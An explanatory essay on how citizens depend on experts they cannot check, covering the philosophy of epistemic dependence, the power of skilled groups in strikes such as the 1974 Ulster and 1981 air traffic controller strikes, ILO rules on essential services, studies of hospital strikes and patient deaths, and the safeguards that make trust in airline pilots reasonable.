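# Depending on Experts: Can Citizens Guide Systems They Cannot Judge for Themselves?

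## Why modern citizens depend on experts they cannot check

People in modern societies rely every day on work they could neither do nor check themselves. Engineers keep the power on, doctors choose treatments, air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and programmers write the software that all of them use. This dependence is also political, because citizens in a democracy have the last word on public affairs, many of which only specialists understand.

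An expert is a person or system with far more knowledge or skill in a field than most people have. A layperson is anyone without that expertise, so a heart surgeon is a layperson about bridges. *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy* (Christensen, Holst and Molander, 2022) adds two conditions from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. An expert must have a substantial body of true beliefs about the field, since someone may know slightly more than others about a subject nobody knows much about. An expert must also be able to apply those beliefs to new questions, as an engineer does when building a safe bridge in unfamiliar terrain.

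On an ordinary day, someone might drink a glass of tap water, collect a prescription and catch a flight, relying on experts each time. For the water, she relies on the engineers who run the treatment works, the chemists who set the dose of disinfectant, the laboratory staff who test samples and the crews who mend the mains. She can check whether the water looks cloudy or smells odd, but she cannot taste lead or see bacteria.

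For the prescription, she relies on her doctor's diagnosis, the researchers who tried the drug on patients, a factory and a pharmacist. She can compare the label with what the doctor wrote. But according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), consumers usually cannot tell by smell, touch or sight whether a medicine is safe or will work. Having a tablet tested in a laboratory would be of limited help, because the agency says that testing alone does not ensure quality, and it also requires manufacturers to keep their systems and equipment up to date. For the flight, she depends on pilots, mechanics, controllers and the aircraft's designers, and she can check little more than the weather and the name of the airline. A safe landing is only weak evidence that they did their work properly, because a badly maintained aircraft usually lands safely too.

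In *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber gave the example of a streetcar passenger who, unless he is a physicist, has no idea how the car moves, but counts on it and plans his day accordingly. Weber was willing to bet that even the economists in his audience would each give a different answer if asked why money buys things. He concluded that modern people do not know more about the conditions they live under than people in earlier societies, who understood their own tools far better. Modern people differ, he argued, in believing that they could find out if they wished.

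People could learn enough to judge almost any single thing for themselves, but not everything. As Guerrero (2016) puts it in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, the division of labour brings a division of knowledge. People who do only one kind of work find out more about it, so the total stock of knowledge grows, while the number of years one person can spend learning hardly does. Each person's share therefore shrinks. Longer schooling does not reverse this, because advanced schooling is itself specialised: ten years of medical training produce a cardiologist who is a layperson about aircraft engines, tax law and much of the rest of medicine.

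Christensen and colleagues imagine a cabinet of experienced ministers, most with degrees and a few with doctorates. Even together, the ministers would know far too little to explain a sudden surge in infections or predict what a cap on gas prices would do to the energy market. A degree does not enable a citizen to assess a virologist's reasoning either, however well the virologist explains it. In 1946 the sociologist Alfred Schütz hoped for a "well-informed citizen", somewhere between the expert and the man on the street, who could at least decide which experts were competent. Christensen and colleagues object that he said little about what such a citizen would need to know to do this.

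### Hardwig's argument

If most of what people believe rests on other people's evidence, are they rational to believe it? The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) began *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of his own beliefs, among them that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalled because of the carburettor and that his irregular heartbeat was of a particular type. He had evidence for none of them, and he could imagine collecting it for any one, but not for all. Epistemic dependence means having to believe something because others have the evidence, without being able to check it oneself.

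His argument needs an expert, A, a layperson, B, and a claim, p.

1. A has carried out an inquiry and has evidence for p. B has not, and may lack the training or even the talent to do so.
2. B does have evidence about A, for instance that A has done the necessary work and knows the subject.
3. So B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p.
4. That makes B's own belief in p rational, even if B could not judge A's evidence or follow A's explanation of it.

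In step 2, B still has no evidence for p, because hearing about A does not strengthen the case for p. If another expert, C, has evidence against p, only A's evidence counts against C's, and B's confidence in A adds nothing. B might also ask a third party whether A is any good, as patients do when they ask their doctor about local cardiologists, but this only lengthens the chain of trust. The chain must still end with someone who has looked into whether p is true.

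Step 4 is the one a traditional philosopher would resist, and Hardwig defends it mainly by pointing out what denying it would imply. A very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and the more the culture as a whole found out, the less rational its members would become, since each could check a smaller part of what was known. That seems absurd, which is a good reason to think dependence can be rational in general, but it does not help anyone find out whether step 2 is true of a particular expert.

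Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, even after studying the matter. Kant made "think for oneself" one of his basic maxims for avoiding error, and many people would call it the core of being rational, but Hardwig calls it a romantic ideal. He grants that a talented person could escape dependence on any given expert, but someone who tried to escape from all of them would end up with crude and untested beliefs about nearly everything. In his view, a patient whose doctors disagree should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on the illness. Laypeople can raise objections, even devastating ones, but only someone with the expertise can tell whether an objection is devastating. A layperson may therefore have to accept that his objection fails although it still seems good to him.

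Hardwig's position is less submissive than it sounds. He defines an expert as someone who has conducted sustained and relevant inquiry, and whose views are therefore less likely to be wrong than an untrained guess. He does not require experts to be right, because then even they often could not say who the experts were. When the best experts disagree, he thinks laypeople should suspend belief or, if they cannot, admit to choosing on non-rational grounds.

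Experts also depend on colleagues they cannot check, even inside their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of high-energy light produced "charmed" particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. One of the 99, William Bugg, told Hardwig how the team had worked. The equipment and the improvements to the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years. Around 50 physicists then spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places shared the analysis. They looked through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 events and found 47 that showed charm. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data.

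None of the 99 could vouch for the whole paper. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. They were all experimentalists, so they could not have revised the theory if the result required it, and neither they nor the theorists could have built the equipment. A lone physicist with a very long life would not have done better, because the result would have been obsolete before he finished; Bugg expected another group to improve on it within three years. Particle physics is an extreme case, but Hardwig notes that most footnotes in any field are appeals to authority. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the 99 know the result only as a group.

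### Experts with interests of their own

Hardwig allows one important exception to deference. A layperson may rationally refuse to believe an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter a great deal for laypeople but less among experts, who can test one another's arguments and expose dishonesty. Guerrero argues that philosophers have neglected these suspicions by concentrating on cases like a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to mislead anybody. He is concerned with experts who do have a reason, such as a doctor who wants a patient to accept that a bad outcome was bad luck, or a scientist who wants a grant.

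In economists' terms, the principal is the party that wants work done, and the agent is the party that does it, usually knowing more. Patients, clients and managers are principals, and their doctors, lawyers and specialist staff are agents. Guerrero argues that principals have to take the possibility of deception seriously, though he does not claim that agents generally deceive them. He adds that expertise makes deception harder to rule out, because a layperson has little independent sense of whether an expert's claim is plausible, and few people other than experts to confirm it. A layperson can still go by indirect signs, such as a post at a well-regarded institute, but reading these also takes some knowledge. If Guerrero is right about how common such cases are, Hardwig's exception covers a large part of ordinary life, and how far deference is rational depends on what keeps the experts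 honest.

### Officials and their masters

Governments are principals too. Weber's *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of his *Economy and Society* (English edition 1968), argues that a political master always faces trained officials as a dilettante faces an expert. This holds whether the master is a king, an elected parliament or the people themselves, even if the people can hold referendums and remove officials. An absolute king may be the worst placed, because he hears only from his officials, while a constitutional ruler can also draw on public criticism. When Frederick the Great of Prussia decreed the abolition of serfdom, his officials ignored the decrees as an amateur's passing ideas. Officials also deliberately widen the gap by keeping what they know secret, and they prefer a poorly informed parliament. Electing officials does not solve the problem, because laypeople can judge an official's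 qualifications only after seeing him serve. One old remedy was to seat several experts on a council so that they could keep each other in check.

The governed also cannot easily replace the bureaucratic apparatus, because it rests on expert training, specialised work and long habit. If it stopped, Weber expected chaos that substitutes improvised from the population would struggle to control. He thought the same of large private firms. But he did not infer that indispensable people are therefore powerful, since slaves were indispensable in slave economies and had no power. A single official is also only a small cog who normally cannot start or stop the machine.

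Weber's evidence is a set of historical cases he selected, and two of them support different conclusions. Officials kept Frederick's decrees from taking effect, yet Weber says the same type of official carries on smoothly under an enemy occupation once the occupier has replaced the people at the top. A master who cannot judge the work can keep it going more easily than he can change it. This may explain the difference, since an occupier mostly wants the trains and tax offices to run as before, whereas Frederick wanted something new.

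### Withdrawal, judgement and direction

These cases combine three distinct problems. Withdrawal is the loss of an expert service because its providers stop or fail, or because someone stops them. The problem of judgement is how a layperson can tell whether an expert is competent and honest. The problem of direction arises when experts, even competent and honest ones, pursue aims that the public does not share.

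Direction is the easiest of these to overlook, because a disagreement about aims can look like a disagreement about facts. Christensen and colleagues use the coronavirus pandemic as their example. Epidemiologists know more than most people about how a virus spreads, but they have no special knowledge of how to weigh deaths and illness against economic losses and restrictions on civil liberties. Epidemiologists saw mass demonstrations as potential super-spreader events and therefore as something to prohibit, while legal experts stressed the demonstrators' right to free expression. Better virology would not have settled that disagreement, and political philosophers have long disputed who should settle it.

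A hospital can solve any one of the three problems and still have the other two. Suppose a town has secured its hospital against withdrawal. The nurses are content with their contract, reserve staff are on call and the generators work, so the wards never close. A surgeon there may still operate badly or recommend operations that nobody needs, and the patients would be unlikely to know. The managers may still spend the budget on heart surgery when the town wants a maternity ward.

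Even if outside doctors audit every operation, publish the results and find the staff skilled and truthful, the staff can still leave together for better pay in the city. They may also try to prolong life for as long as possible, when many of their patients would choose a few comfortable months at home.

Even if a town elects its hospital's board, the board adopts the residents' priorities, and the staff believe in them, the hospital can still fail its patients. A surgeon who wants exactly what the patient wants can have out-of-date training, and a shortage of anaesthetists can shut the operating theatre. Progress on one problem can also make another worse. If an audit exposes two bad surgeons and the hospital dismisses them, the remaining surgeons are better on average, but there may be nobody to operate at night.

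## What strikes in essential services show about the power of small skilled groups

A few hundred power station workers can cut off a whole region's electricity by stopping work, and striking air traffic controllers can ground a country's airlines. Yet Weber observed that indispensable people are not always powerful, and this is true of these workers too. A strike in Northern Ireland in 1974 brought down a government in two weeks, while more than 11,000 American controllers lost their jobs after striking in 1981. Much of the difference came from how quickly someone else could do the work and how long the public could manage without it.

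### Maintenance workers in a tobacco factory

One of the best-known studies of this kind of power took place in factories where nobody was on strike. The French sociologist Michel Crozier surveyed France's state tobacco monopoly, which ran about thirty factories. *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case based on his survey, describes workshops that each had 60 to 120 production workers, most of them women with little training, and about a dozen highly skilled maintenance workers. Each maintenance worker had sole charge of three machines, which he adjusted, serviced and repaired.

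Rules settled almost everything in the factory. Engineers fixed the production norms, seniority decided who got which post, and everyone had complete job security. Machine breakdowns were the main exception, and only the maintenance workers could fix them. If a breakdown lasted less than an hour and a half, the production workers had to work harder afterwards to make up the lost output. If it lasted longer, they went to an annex to do duller, worse-paid work, or moved to other machines in order of seniority. The foremen could not hurry the repair, because the maintenance workers answered to the factory's technical engineer.

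Only 33 per cent of the production workers said that the maintenance workers did what they could to repair machines quickly. They were more polite about the maintenance workers they dealt with themselves. While 52 per cent said that their colleagues got on well with the maintenance workers, 84 per cent said that they themselves did.

Crozier's *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of his 1964 book, also compares what 58 workers in two factories thought of the maintenance workers. Machine operators dealt with the maintenance workers all the time, while the workers who received the finished goods or moved materials never did. Of the operators, 45 per cent said that the maintenance workers did their best and 5 per cent said that they did not care. Among the others, each figure was 25 per cent. Crozier thinks the people who depended most directly on the maintenance workers found it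 hardest to criticise them. He does not think the operators simply knew them better and judged them more fairly, because the operators complained more than the others about the technical service as a whole and about their workload.

That is a lot to infer from 58 people, and it is hard to tell suppressed resentment from no resentment. But the production workers had reasons to be careful. About three-quarters of them paid dues to one of two unions, and maintenance workers held the leading posts in both. The production workers therefore relied on the same group to repair their machines and to represent them.

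In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier concludes that where rules make nearly everything predictable, people who control a remaining source of uncertainty have power over those it affects. The fewer such sources remain, the more power each one gives. Managers who regulate everyone else more tightly therefore make their experts more independent, as long as nobody can reduce the experts' own work to rules. He adds that French public employees could paralyse an office by following every instruction exactly, since no set of rules covers everything and managers always need some goodwill. Crozier warns that his model reflects the French character of his two case studies.

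### Uncertainty, centrality and replacement

Crozier's idea reached Canada through a footnote. Hickson, in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), recalls reading in an American textbook that Crozier was about to publish a book linking power to the control of uncertainty. He proposed to the University of Alberta that a team develop and test the idea. The result was the 1971 paper by Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, which set out to explain why some departments of an organisation have more say than others. It traced a department's power to three conditions:

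- **Coping with uncertainty.** The department deals with unpredictable events so that others can work normally. Facing uncertainty is not enough, since a department that handles it badly gives nobody a reason to rely on it.
- **Centrality.** Many other activities depend on the department's work, and they suffer soon after it stops.
- **Being hard to replace.** Nobody else inside or outside the organisation can readily do the work.

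The tobacco maintenance workers met all three. They fixed breakdowns, production stopped without them, and no one else in the workshop could do the repairs. They also took care to stay hard to replace. Crozier reports that blueprints and maintenance instructions had disappeared from the factories, so operators and foremen had nothing to learn from. Weber's officials protected their position similarly, by keeping their knowledge secret.

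The conditions work together. The slaves Weber discussed were central too, but an owner could replace any one of them and would use violence against those who stopped work together. A strike requires that workers can stop as a group and survive the consequences, which the theory takes for granted.

Hickson's team tested the theory in small breweries and then packaging factories, because each had the same easily understood set of departments. Hickson says that the results were clear, and he attributes the paper's popularity to its having put "intuitively obvious" ideas into a usable form. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) later used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities, and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. These studies concern influence inside organisations, so they do not show whether the same conditions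 give strikers power over the public.

The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone looked at whole industries instead of departments. He used "positional power" to mean workers' ability to disrupt the work of many others because of their place in the economy. He measured it with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. If many industries use a product heavily, the workers who make it can cause damage far beyond their own workplace. Perrone's *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983) relates this power to how readily workers strike. Workers with more of it don't necessarily strike more often, because an employer who fears a strike may settle before it starts. An industry with few strikes may therefore have very powerful workers.

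The measure can mislead about essential services because input-output tables record spending, and how much is spent on something is a poor guide to what happens without it. A bakery may spend far more on flour than on electricity, but it can buy flour from another mill. The tables also don't show how long it would take to train new workers or how much of a product customers have in stock.

### An illustration with numbers

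A simple formula brings these factors together:

damage = daily harm × (days on strike, capped at the days until substitutes arrive, minus days of stock)

If the stock outlasts the strike or the wait for substitutes, the damage is zero. As an invented example, suppose there are two groups of 500 workers, and going without what either group supplies costs the public £10 million a day. The first group runs power stations. There is no stock of electricity, and the government would need 60 days to find replacements. The second group works at fuel depots. Customers have enough fuel for 10 days, and the government can have army drivers and retired staff in place after 12.

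| Length of strike | Power stations: no stock, substitutes after 60 days | Fuel depots: 10 days' stock, substitutes after 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | £50 million | nothing |
| 14 days | £140 million | £20 million |
| 60 days | £600 million | £20 million |

A two-week strike at the power stations does seven times as much damage as one at the depots, although the groups are the same size and their work is equally valuable. If the strikes last two months, the one at the power stations does thirty times as much. The power workers also lose very little compared with the harm they cause. If each loses £100 a day in pay, the group loses £50,000 a day while the public loses £10 million.

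Whether stocks or substitutes help more depends on how long a strike lasts. If power stations could hold ten days' stock, the damage from a two-week strike would fall from £140 million to £40 million. The stock would make much less difference to a 60-day strike, which would still cost £500 million. Cutting the wait for substitutes from 60 days to 30 would not reduce the damage from a two-week strike, but it would halve the damage from a 60-day one. A government that fears short, sudden strikes should therefore build up stocks where it can, and one that fears long strikes should train substitutes.

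The formula leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, daily harm often rises the longer a strike lasts. A week of uncollected rubbish is unpleasant, but two months of it may spread disease. Second, substitutes may provide only part of the service, so the harm continues at a lower level.

### Northern Ireland, May 1974

In January 1974 a government in which Protestant unionists and mainly Catholic nationalists shared power for the first time took office in Northern Ireland. Many unionists opposed it and particularly disliked a planned Council of Ireland, which would have given the Irish Republic a role in some of the province's affairs. In the British general election of February, unionists who rejected these arrangements won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats. The Ulster Workers' Council, a group of Protestant trade unionists, demanded new elections to the Northern Ireland Assembly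 and called a general strike for 15 May.

On the first morning many people went to work as usual. Loyalist paramilitaries then put up barricades and threatened people who kept working, and power station workers cut the electricity supply. The most important station was Ballylumford, near Larne, where most of the staff were Protestants. Factories closed as the power failed. On 21 May the head of Britain's Trades Union Congress, Len Murray, led a march back to work in Belfast, and only about 200 people joined him.

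The British government had thousands of soldiers in the province, but the army advised that it could not run the power stations without the cooperation of their staff, including the engineers and managers. On 27 May soldiers did take over a number of petrol stations, which take much less skill to run. The strike leaders replied by threatening to withdraw the remaining essential services. The authorities also feared that the water and sewage systems would fail without electricity. Brian Faulkner, the unionist head of the power-sharing government, resigned on 28 May, and his government collapsed after less than five months in office.

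The strike lasted 14 days and closed much of the economy for most of that time, but its political effects were greater. The British government resumed direct rule of Northern Ireland, and unionists and nationalists did not share power again until December 1999. During the strike, on 17 May, loyalist bombs in Dublin and Monaghan killed 33 people.

The first strike had other advantages besides the power workers. Intimidation kept many people at home, and a large part of the Protestant population came to support the strike. But when loyalist leaders called another general strike in May 1977, the Ballylumford workers refused to join, the power stayed on, and the strike failed. The comparison is imperfect, because the police and army were also better prepared in 1977 and fewer unionists supported the strikers. Even so, it suggests that the government could have outlasted the first strike if the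 power had stayed on.

### The American air traffic controllers, August 1981

On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization, wanted a large pay rise, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement. The law prohibited federal employees like them from striking. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. On 5 August he dismissed the 11,345 who had not returned and barred them from working for the Federal Aviation Administration again.

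The controllers seemed to have at least as much bargaining power as the Ulster power workers. Airlines cannot store flights, nearly every commercial flight needed a controller, and a new controller took years to train. But the government could reopen the airways without training anyone first. About 3,000 supervisors who had been controllers themselves went back to the towers and radar rooms, along with some 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and around 900 from the armed forces.

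The government had planned for a strike, and it also reduced the work by sharply cutting the number of flights and spacing out the aircraft that still flew. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights in the first days, but about four-fifths of the normal schedule was soon running. Airline pilots kept flying, and most of the public supported the president. The strikers had expected that the country could not do without them, but it needed fewer of them than they had thought.

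The controllers lost their careers, and in October the government withdrew their union's right to represent anyone. The ban on rehiring them lasted until 1993. The strike also harmed the public, first through cancelled flights and then through years of restricted traffic. The government had hoped to restore normal staffing within two years, but it took closer to ten. In terms of the formula, the substitutes arrived almost at once but provided less than the full service, so the damage continued at a reduced rate long after the strike had failed.

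The two cases therefore differ in more than the strikers' skill. In 1974 the British government could not replace the power workers, and many people in Northern Ireland sided with them. In 1981 the American government had a reserve of trained people, a way to reduce demand, and public support. The law against striking helped Reagan because he could do without the workers he dismissed for breaking it. A similar law in Belfast would not have given the government anyone to run the Ballylumford power station.

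### What the law allows

International labour law is meant to separate the strikes that a state may prohibit from those it must tolerate. The main standards come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions are represented. Its Committee on Freedom of Association has dealt with complaints about strike bans for decades, and the 2006 edition of the ILO's *Freedom of Association* collects its decisions. A service is essential in the strict sense if interrupting it would put some or all of the population at clear and imminent risk of death, injury or illness.

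The committee counts hospitals, electricity, water, telephones, police, firefighting and air traffic control as essential. It does not count airline pilots, railways, ports, banks, fuel supply or schools. It also lists state tobacco monopolies, such as the one Crozier studied, among the non-essential services whose workers should keep the right to strike. The economic damage a strike causes, however large, is never enough on its own to make a service essential.

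Either group can keep an airline on the ground, so the rules for controllers and pilots probably differ because of safety. Pilots who strike before take-off leave passengers stranded but unharmed, whereas controllers who stop work may leave aircraft in the air without guidance. The committee extends the rule for controllers to go-slows, working to rule and mass sick leave, reasoning that these can be just as dangerous as a full strike.

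The list of essential services can change with circumstances. Refuse collection starts as non-essential but may become essential if a strike lasts long enough to threaten health. The committee also distinguishes between jobs within a service, holding that hospital gardeners and labourers should keep the right to strike even though nurses may lose it.

When a state takes away the right to strike, it owes the workers something in return. The ILO committee asks for conciliation first and then, if that fails, arbitration by an impartial body whose decision binds both sides. The proceedings must be quick, the state must carry out the award promptly, and the employer must give up the right to lock workers out. The committee doubted the independence of one tribunal because a minister had appointed all five members. It also objects when a legislature uses its control of the budget to avoid paying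 what the arbitrators awarded. Arbitration is a poor substitute for the right to strike if the government, as the workers' employer, can choose the arbitrators or ignore their award.

A minimum service is a milder restriction. Most staff may strike, but enough must keep working to meet basic needs, as when a hospital keeps its emergency department open. States may also require a minimum service in services that are not strictly essential, if these are of fundamental public importance or a long strike would cause an acute national crisis. Unions should help define the minimum alongside employers and the authorities, because an employer acting alone could set it so high that the strike had no effect.

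Britain tried a stricter version with the Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023, which allowed ministers to set minimum service levels in six areas, including health, fire services, transport and border security. The minimum for passenger trains was 40 per cent of the normal timetable. An employer could then issue a "work notice" naming the staff who had to work. Employees who ignored it risked dismissal, and a union that took no reasonable steps to make its members comply could be sued for damages.

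Employers avoided using the new power. In January 2024 the train drivers' union ASLEF announced five extra strike days in response to reports that the operator LNER would issue work notices. LNER decided not to issue them, and the union called off the extra days. The episode shows why employers hesitated to use notices, which might secure some trains on one day but prolong the dispute. Parliament repealed the Act through the Employment Rights Act 2025.

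Employers, by contrast, have objected that the ILO's rules give workers too much freedom to strike. In 2012 their representatives walked out of an ILO committee, and in 2014 the International Organisation of Employers complained that ILO experts had created an "almost unrestricted" freedom to strike. Novitz (2017), in *The Restricted Right to Strike*, finds that an odd description of such detailed limits. She also points out that the rules began with the Committee on Freedom of Association, where employers and governments have a say, and she considers them proportionate.

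Novitz also points to a limit on the purpose of a strike. The ILO's principles do not protect purely political strikes, although unions may protest against a government's economic and social policies. She argues that privatisation, contracting out and cuts to public services remain legitimate subjects because they affect workers' jobs and conditions. The Ulster strike would have been hard to defend on these terms, because its leaders demanded new elections and relied mainly on disrupting electricity, an essential service.

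A more basic disagreement was whether the ILO's treaties protect a right to strike at all. Convention 87, the 1948 treaty on freedom of association, does not mention strikes. In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body asked the International Court of Justice to decide. The court's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, an advisory opinion of 21 May 2026, concluded by ten votes to four that the convention does protect the right. The court reasoned that the treaty gives unions the right to organise their "activities", a word whose ordinary meaning can include strikes. It found support in the views of most member states and of the ILO's supervisory bodies, but some states had objected, and the records of the original negotiations were inconclusive.

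The International Court of Justice said it was not deciding the content or scope of the right to strike, or the conditions for using it. Unions can therefore cite the opinion against a government that denies any right to strike, but not as proof that air traffic controllers or nurses must have that right. The definition of essential services, the lists of them and the minimum service rules remain open to dispute. The United States has never joined Convention 87.

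### What happens to patients

The case for restricting hospital strikes depends on whether patients die because of them. Researchers have reached different conclusions, partly because they have studied different professions.

*Do Strikes Kill?* (Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner, 2012) studied nurses' strikes in New York State over about two decades. It compared patients admitted to a hospital during a strike with those admitted to the same hospital at other times, and used hospitals without strikes to account for area-wide changes. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3 per cent more likely to die in hospital and 5.7 per cent more likely to be readmitted within 30 days. Since only about 2 per cent of patients die in hospital, this meant fewer than four extra deaths per thousand admissions. The study estimated that 138 of the 38,228 patients admitted during strikes died who would otherwise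 have lived.

Patients admitted during the strikes were about as ill as those admitted at other times and received about as much treatment. This makes it less likely that the hospitals had merely sent the healthier patients home. The strikes did about as much harm in hospitals that hired replacement nurses as in those that did not. Even a qualified replacement may do the job less well if she doesn't know the ward, its equipment or the doctors.

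Doctors' strikes seem to have had a different effect. *Doctors' strikes and mortality* (Solveig Cunningham and colleagues, 2008) reviewed seven studies of five strikes between 1976 and 2003 that lasted from nine days to seventeen weeks. In every study, deaths either stayed the same or fell. These results don't show that patients can do without doctors, because hospitals postponed planned operations, some of which carry a risk of death, and doctors usually kept emergency care going. The figures for a strike may also leave out patients who die later because of a delayed diagnosis.

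Ryan Essex and colleagues (2022) conducted a meta-analysis of 14 studies of hospital deaths, covering about 770,000 admissions during strikes and just over a million at other times. The risk of death was 9 per cent lower during strikes, but the range of uncertainty ran from 37 per cent lower to 31 per cent higher, so the difference was not significant. This result is compatible with Gruber and Kleiner's estimate of an 18 per cent increase, which lies well within that range. Because the average combines strikes by doctors and nurses in countries with very different hospitals, it is also of little use for predicting the effect of a nurses' strike in a particular place.

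Strikes by doctors can harm patients even when deaths do not rise. Daniel Furnivall and colleagues (2018) examined the 2016 strikes by junior doctors in England and found no measurable change in deaths. But hospitals admitted roughly 30,000 fewer patients than expected and cancelled about 100,000 more outpatient appointments than usual. Many of those patients waited longer in pain or worry.

This evidence supports keeping emergency and intensive care open during every strike and being especially cautious when nurses stop work, rather than treating all health workers alike. The doctors' strikes probably did so little harm to survival because senior colleagues and emergency cover replaced the strikers, which is what a minimum service is meant to ensure.

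### A hold over the public, or a protection for workers

The strongest complaint against these strikes is that they let a minority impose its will on people outside the dispute, such as passengers and patients, who did not set the workers' pay and cannot agree to their demands. The strikers' power also does not depend on how good their case is. A power station worker can do far more damage by striking for a week than a home carer, even if the carer is worse paid and more overworked. In Ulster, a group with this kind of power helped to remove a government that had a majority in an elected assembly.

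Laypeople also have trouble judging the dispute itself. If controllers say that long shifts make flying dangerous, passengers cannot easily tell whether this is a warning or a bargaining position, and it may well be both. The American controllers complained of stress and fatigue while they demanded a large pay rise, and the public had little way of separating the safety concern from the pay claim.

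Workers still have strong reasons to want the right to strike. Someone whose skill is useful to only one employer cannot easily threaten to leave. An air traffic controller who resigns, for example, may find no other employer of controllers in the country. If the state is also the employer, it can refuse a pay rise, prohibit a strike and appoint the people who settle the dispute, which is why the ILO committee insists on impartial arbitration. Striking gives these workers a way to make the employer also lose something when it refuses their demands.

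The public can benefit from strikes too. Experts often learn that a service is failing long before its users do, and a strike is at least more convincing than a complaint because strikers lose pay. Novitz notes that workers who resist contracting out want to save their own jobs but may also worry about the quality of the service that follows. A government that needs many people's cooperation also has to take some account of what they will refuse to do.

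Both readings can be true of the same strike, so it is more useful to ask how much harm the workers need to be able to threaten. A walkout by controllers in mid-shift or nurses in intensive care would be so dangerous that binding arbitration seems a fair substitute for the right to strike, provided that the arbitrators are independent and the state pays what they award. When pilots, teachers or railway staff strike, the public mostly faces inconvenience and expense, so a ban would take away the workers' main protection while preventing much less harm. Requiring a minimum service during a strike suits the cases in between, such as a hospital that can postpone hip replacements but must keep treating heart attacks.

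Governments can also reduce the harm from strikes without changing the law, by stockpiling supplies, cross-training staff and keeping a reserve of qualified people. The same measures help in an epidemic or after an accident. But a state that can replace its experts at short notice has less reason to listen to them, as striking US air traffic controllers found in 1981, when the government replaced them.

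## Why passengers trust pilots they cannot assess

Airline passengers trust their lives to two pilots they have usually never met. Even if they talked to the pilots before take-off, they would learn very little about how either would handle an engine fire. Their trust is reasonable mostly because other people train, examine and monitor pilots, and because figures on passenger deaths are public.

### The safeguards around a pilot

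On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf deliberately crashed the aircraft into the French Alps while the captain was out of the cockpit. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, described both men's qualifications. The captain's qualifications were fairly typical for an airline pilot.

Every pilot needs a licence, which keeps out people who have never properly learned to fly. The captain had trained for more than two years, in Bremen and Arizona. A licence is only as reliable as the authority that issues it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, audits how well states oversee safety. The average score in 2025 was 69 per cent, and a shortage of qualified technical staff was one of the main weaknesses.

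Flying hours show how much practice a pilot has had in real weather and traffic. The Germanwings captain had 6,763 hours. He had been a co-pilot for nearly nine years before the airline made him a captain. Pilots earn lower wages for years while they gain this experience, and airlines pay the senior colleagues who fly beside them. But hours are a crude measure, because a pilot can fly thousands without facing an emergency.

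Pilots also need a type rating, a qualification for one model of aircraft or a closely related family. It helps keep a good pilot from applying the habits of one cockpit in another. The captain had qualified on the Airbus A320 in 2005 and needed further ratings when he moved to the larger A340 and A330. Either the airline or the pilot may pay for a type rating.

Pilots' skills fade, especially those they rarely use. European airlines therefore send their pilots for a check about every six months. It usually takes place in a simulator, where an examiner can make an engine fail just after take-off, which many pilots never experience in the air. The airline pays for the simulator and goes without the pilot for the day.

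Pilots' regular medical examinations are meant to catch conditions such as heart disease and failing eyesight. Pilots who fail may lose their income and careers, so they have a reason to hide an illness, as the co-pilot who deliberately crashed Flight 9525 did.

In the cockpit, one pilot flies while the other checks the settings and speaks up when something looks wrong. This catches slips that even excellent pilots make, such as selecting the wrong altitude. The second pilot costs the airline another salary, and some companies would like to manage with one pilot during the cruise.

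Monitoring works only if the second person is willing to speak up and the first one listens. In 1977 a KLM captain began his take-off on Tenerife while another Boeing 747 was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway, and the captain dismissed the question. The collision killed 583 people. Airlines later trained crews to challenge each other regardless of rank.

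Airlines also pay to equip their planes with a flight data recorder, which stores instrument readings, and a voice recorder, which stores cockpit sounds. After an accident, investigators can use the recordings to find errors that a dead crew cannot report and that a surviving crew may misremember or deny. They can then use these findings to help prevent similar accidents.

In 1974, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed in fog just short of Charlotte, North Carolina. The crew had been chatting about things unrelated to the flight and had lost track of their altitude. After reviewing this and similar accidents, American regulators in 1981 banned all the country's airline crews from non-essential conversation and activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, normally below 10,000 feet.

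Accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts. The BEA says its only purpose is to improve safety. Pilots, mechanics and managers have more reason to be honest with investigators who are not trying to punish them. But when the Germanwings voice recording suggested a deliberate act, the BEA had to pass its evidence to the judicial authorities immediately, although it continued its own inquiry. Taxpayers fund the investigators, while airlines and manufacturers bear much of the cost of the changes that follow.

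The public and other airlines can learn from an investigation only if its findings are published. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, found that states had completed only 63 per cent of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 in line with international rules (IATA, 2026). The figure was 81 per cent in the former Soviet countries of the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19 per cent in Africa.

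Confidential reporting catches mistakes that have not yet killed anyone. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

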